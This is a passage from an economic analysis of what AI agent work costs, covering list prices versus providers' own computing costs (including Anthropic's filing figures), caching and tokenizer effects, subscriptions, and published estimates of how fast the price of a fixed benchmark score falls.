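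The cost also depends on the kind of work. The estimated success rate in the later report was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If attempts at both cost the same, a finished piece of serving code would cost about three times as much as a finished monitoring task. It is also hard to decide what counts as one monitoring task, since an agent that watches a training run for a week could be counted as completing one task or seven.

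In the September analysis, another AI system judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, the success rates are too high and any cost per finished task calculated from them is too low. Over the six months before September, researchers had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and the daily token bill excludes the cost of their time.

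High spending at OpenAI is weak evidence that its researchers find the agents worth the money. The company does not limit how much AI its staff can use, so an individual researcher has little reason to avoid a wasteful run. According to 凤凰网, some other companies encouraged high use by ranking employees by how much AI they used, which led to "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible with little regard for the output.

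Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that OpenAI research on business customers found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. This is another reason not to treat a large AI bill as a measure of work done, though it is not good evidence that the heavy users wasted their money, because revenue depends on much besides AI.

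## List prices, providers' own costs and how fast both fall

Nearly every dollar figure in the earlier sections is a token count multiplied by a list price. List prices can differ greatly from what the provider spends to run the model and from what a particular customer pays, and they go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold in a year, though the fall has ranged from less than twofold to several hundredfold depending on the score.

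### Anthropic's margins

The best public evidence on providers' costs is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, gives a figure of about 40 cents per dollar for early 2025. The ratio fell to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. The research company Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost more than its usual supply.

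Because the computing costs include training new models, this ratio gives an upper limit on the cost of serving customers, not the profit margin on running models. Serving customers cost at most 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. The cost is an even smaller share of list price, since many customers pay less than that.

Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, vary. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) cites company projections of roughly 50%, rising towards 77% by 2028. Before the public filing, a second-quarter note from PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated 44%. That looks too low, because it implies direct costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing that quarter. Other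 direct costs, such as fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, might explain part of the gap.

After the filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gave a much higher figure of 85%. If that is a gross margin, serving customers cost Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and over two thirds of its computing costs in the second quarter went to training and other work.

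Computing might therefore cost Anthropic 15% to 58% of what it bills, which would be $15,000 to $58,000 for the $100,000 attack on HAWK. These percentages are company-wide averages, so the margin on one model or one long agent run could be quite different.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that show OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Those costs include research and training, so the loss does not prove that OpenAI sold tokens for less than they cost to produce.

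### The cost of producing a token

A third-quarter note from PitchBook (2026) explains why output costs five or six times as much as input. A model can read a whole prompt in one parallel pass, but it writes one token at a time. For each new token, the processor has to fetch the entire model and the growing record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

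Providers spread this expense by handling many customers' requests together, so that they fetch the model once for all of them. The cost of a token therefore depends on how busy the machines are. According to Tully, Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. One more run on otherwise idle capacity adds almost nothing to the company's costs, but at a busy time the same run takes capacity that another customer would have paid for.

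PitchBook points out that a price cut can reflect either lower costs for the provider or a subsidy. Customers don't need to know which it is. But when two companies' models cost customers different amounts per task, part of the difference may be profit margin, so the figures don't reliably show which model needs more computing.

Newer hardware is better suited to running agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that estimate, each unit of raw computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

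### Open weights on rented processors

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so that anyone can run them. People who do this on their own or rented processors pay for hours of machine time instead of tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines / millions of tokens produced per hour

Jaffe and Sherburn used a price of $2.50 an hour per H100, so a server with eight of them costs $20 an hour. Suppose the server produces 20 million tokens an hour when it runs hundreds of attempts at once, and half a million when it runs a single agent. A million tokens then cost $1 with hundreds of attempts and $40 with a single agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's list price for output is also $40 per million tokens. Rented processors therefore suit repeated sampling much better than one long agent run.

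Most users of open models buy tokens from a company that runs the model. Many companies can offer the same model, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect the price to include little markup over the cost of the processors. In their data on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, open models made up much of the cheap and mid-priced range in November 2025. Closed models had most of the highest scores, so buyers who needed the best results usually had to pay a closed developer's price.

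The investor Tunguz reports that, after spending on agents passed a rate of $100,000 a year, switching to an open model got the same tasks done equally well for 12% of the cost. The switch took a weekend, but it relied on six months of recorded tasks to test the new model. The 12% figure comes from one user's judgement of routine office work, so it may not apply to harder tasks.

### Different bills for the same work

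Anthropic's half-price batch rate would cut the $29 example run to $14.50. An agent can rarely use it, though, because each call depends on the result of the one before. If every batch took an hour, 200 sequential calls would take more than eight days. The discount is far more useful for benchmarks made up of separate questions. Some providers sell priority service, which costs more and returns the same tokens sooner.

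Caching makes a larger difference to the cost of running agents, but some cost-tracking software leaves it out. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking*, the documentation for a Stanford tool, gives a formula that multiplies input and output tokens by their list prices, with no term for cached input. The formula can overstate the bill for a long agent run several-fold.

Developers sometimes change the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, when they release a new model. This can raise the bill even if the list price stays the same. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 25% more tokens, the $29 run costs $36.25. The increase appears in the cost per task but not in the price per million tokens.

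With a flat subscription, the cost of a task depends on how much else the subscriber uses the plan for. The data scientist Kobrosly estimates that it costs $0.87 a month to serve a light user of a $10 coding plan, and $21.31 to serve a heavy user of agents on a $50 plan, who still makes only about 77 requests a day. Tunguz's daily invoices reached $92, more than four times the monthly cost of serving that heavy user. For people who use agents as much as Tunguz, a flat fee would be far below the list price of their tokens, unless they hit the plan's limits first.

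Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that the average price American companies paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 by September, a pace of almost threefold a year. Some of that fall came from buying cheaper models, as frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% in early August to 45% by September. The September average is well below Opus 5's list price of $5 per million input tokens and about half the example run's $1.42 per million tokens, which includes the discount for cached input.

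### Epoch AI's price of thought

To measure how quickly prices fall for work of the same quality, researchers fix a benchmark score and track the cheapest way to reach it. The Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought* does this for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, over about three years. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. At each date, the price of a score is the cost per question of the cheapest model that reaches it. That price drops when a new model reaches the same score for less, and doesn't change when a new model scores higher but costs more.

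The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% per quarter on average. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a roughly 13-fold fall. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on the games. Roodman and Bye extend the trend back to November 2021 using what they call coarser evidence.

The price of reaching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly between those two points, the price falls about 38-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up.

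In their most striking example, the price fell much faster than average. Scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 with a model they call o3 (though the date matches the smaller o3-mini). Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

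Roodman and Bye warn that their numbers are not exact and that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. In a comment on the article, Nils H. Lehr objected that AI companies have sold at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. Anthropic's accounts are some evidence against this. A growing subsidy should have reduced the company's revenue per dollar of computing, which instead rose about fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic is only one company, and the cheapest model for a given score often comes from another.

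Another reader, Mira, argued that the price of finished work falls more slowly, because it also includes retries, checking and a person's approval. The GDPval figures for GPT-5 strongly support this. Running the model accounted for only $0.76 of the $307 total, which included review and rework, so a 13-fold fall in the price of the run would save 70 cents.

### Two other estimates of the decline

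In a 2025 Epoch AI analysis of six benchmarks, Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, based on the slope of a line fitted through all the price drops between March 2023 and December 2024. The cheapest suitable model cost $37.50 per million tokens at the start of that period and $0.12 at the end, and those two prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year.

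These are prices per token, so they overlook the fact that reasoning models use many more tokens per question. Gundlach and colleagues instead priced whole benchmark runs, with token counts from Epoch AI and prices that Artificial Analysis had listed between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂ t + ε

Here t is time in years, ε is the error, and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

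| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval | Price records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The range for software includes 1, so these data are consistent with no fall in the cost of a given score. Software repair is also the only agent task of the three. Cached input makes up much of its cost, and Gundlach and colleagues applied current cache prices to old runs because they had no historical prices. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's newer study cover mathematics, science and games, so the 13-fold rate is weak evidence about long agent runs in software or research.

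Gundlach and colleagues also find that prices fell faster at higher scores. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. The choice of method affects the estimated rate here too. They cite Erol and colleagues, who estimated that cost-of-pass fell only 3.2-fold a year on a similar set of AIME problems.

Open models' prices should follow running costs more closely, so their decline may be the best available guide to how fast providers' own costs fall. The price of a fixed score on GPQA-Diamond from these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for an estimated factor of 1.4 and better algorithms for the remaining 3.2. The overall price fell 5.3-fold, and the rest of that fall, a factor of about 1.15, would come from shrinking profit margins. The factor for margins is 2.5 on AIME, so the split is rough.

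### Why the best score keeps getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall over the same period, because the best score keeps rising. In the invented example below, the cost of reaching each score falls to a tenth every year.

| | Cost of 70% | Cost of 80% | Cost of 90% | Cost of the best score available |
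|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1.00 | not yet possible | not yet possible | $1 |
| Year 2 | $0.10 | $5.00 | not yet possible | $5 |
| Year 3 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $25 |

By the third year, a buyer who accepts 70% pays a hundredth of the original price, while one who always wants the best pays 25 times as much. Epoch AI's objection to Ord's hourly costs is based on the same difference between buying a fixed level of performance and always buying the best.

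The upward trend in the cost of setting records is less certain than the downward trend. It is based on seven record-setting models for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks, and the data end in November 2025. New records also do not always cost more, and on ARC-AGI-1 the December 2025 record cost far less than the one a year earlier.

Many customers buy the newest models. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. For these customers, the list prices of flagship models are a better guide to next year's bill than the price of matching an old benchmark score. Vonng's *A price list for 2036* describes a March 2026 paper that found no clear downward trend in flagship models' prices per token, while budget models' prices halved about every 13 months.

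### The ARC-AGI-1 record as a test

The larger o3-preview run cost $4,560 per task in December 2024, at the price ARC Prize now uses. A 13-fold fall over the following year would bring that to about $350. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 per task, about one-thirtieth of that, and scored higher than the o3-preview run.

Part of the difference arises because the cost of reaching a score falls faster when the score is new. A score of 87.5% was a record in December 2024, and a 38-fold fall in the first year would bring its cost to $120, which is still ten times too high.

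The rest probably comes from the starting point. Epoch AI's rate applies to the cheapest way of reaching a score, and o3-preview may have needed far fewer than the 1,024 samples per task it used. The number it needed is unknown, but each sample cost about $4.45. If 100 samples would have been enough for 87.5%, the starting price was about $445 and the fall to $11.64 was 38-fold, as expected for a new score. If 34 would have been enough, the fall was 13-fold.

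The smaller o3-preview run, which used only six samples, fits the average much better. Claude Opus 4.8 beat that run's score a year and a half later at a fortieth of the cost, a fall of about 12-fold a year.

Individual cases also differ from the average because prices fall in steps. The lowest price for reaching a given score can stay the same for months until a new model cuts it sharply. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, a $0.10 model matched the AIME result of a $1 model about three months later, nearly as large a drop as their fitted rate implies for a whole year. Measuring from just before such a release to just after it gives a much faster decline than starting a month later.

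The well-known cases are unusual. People remember o3-preview because it was so expensive, and an expensive run leaves more room for a later model to be cheaper. Dividing a year-old price for an ordinary benchmark result by 13 gives a reasonable first guess at today's price for the same score. This guess is much less reliable if the original run was wasteful, the score had only just become possible, or the task was a long agent run.
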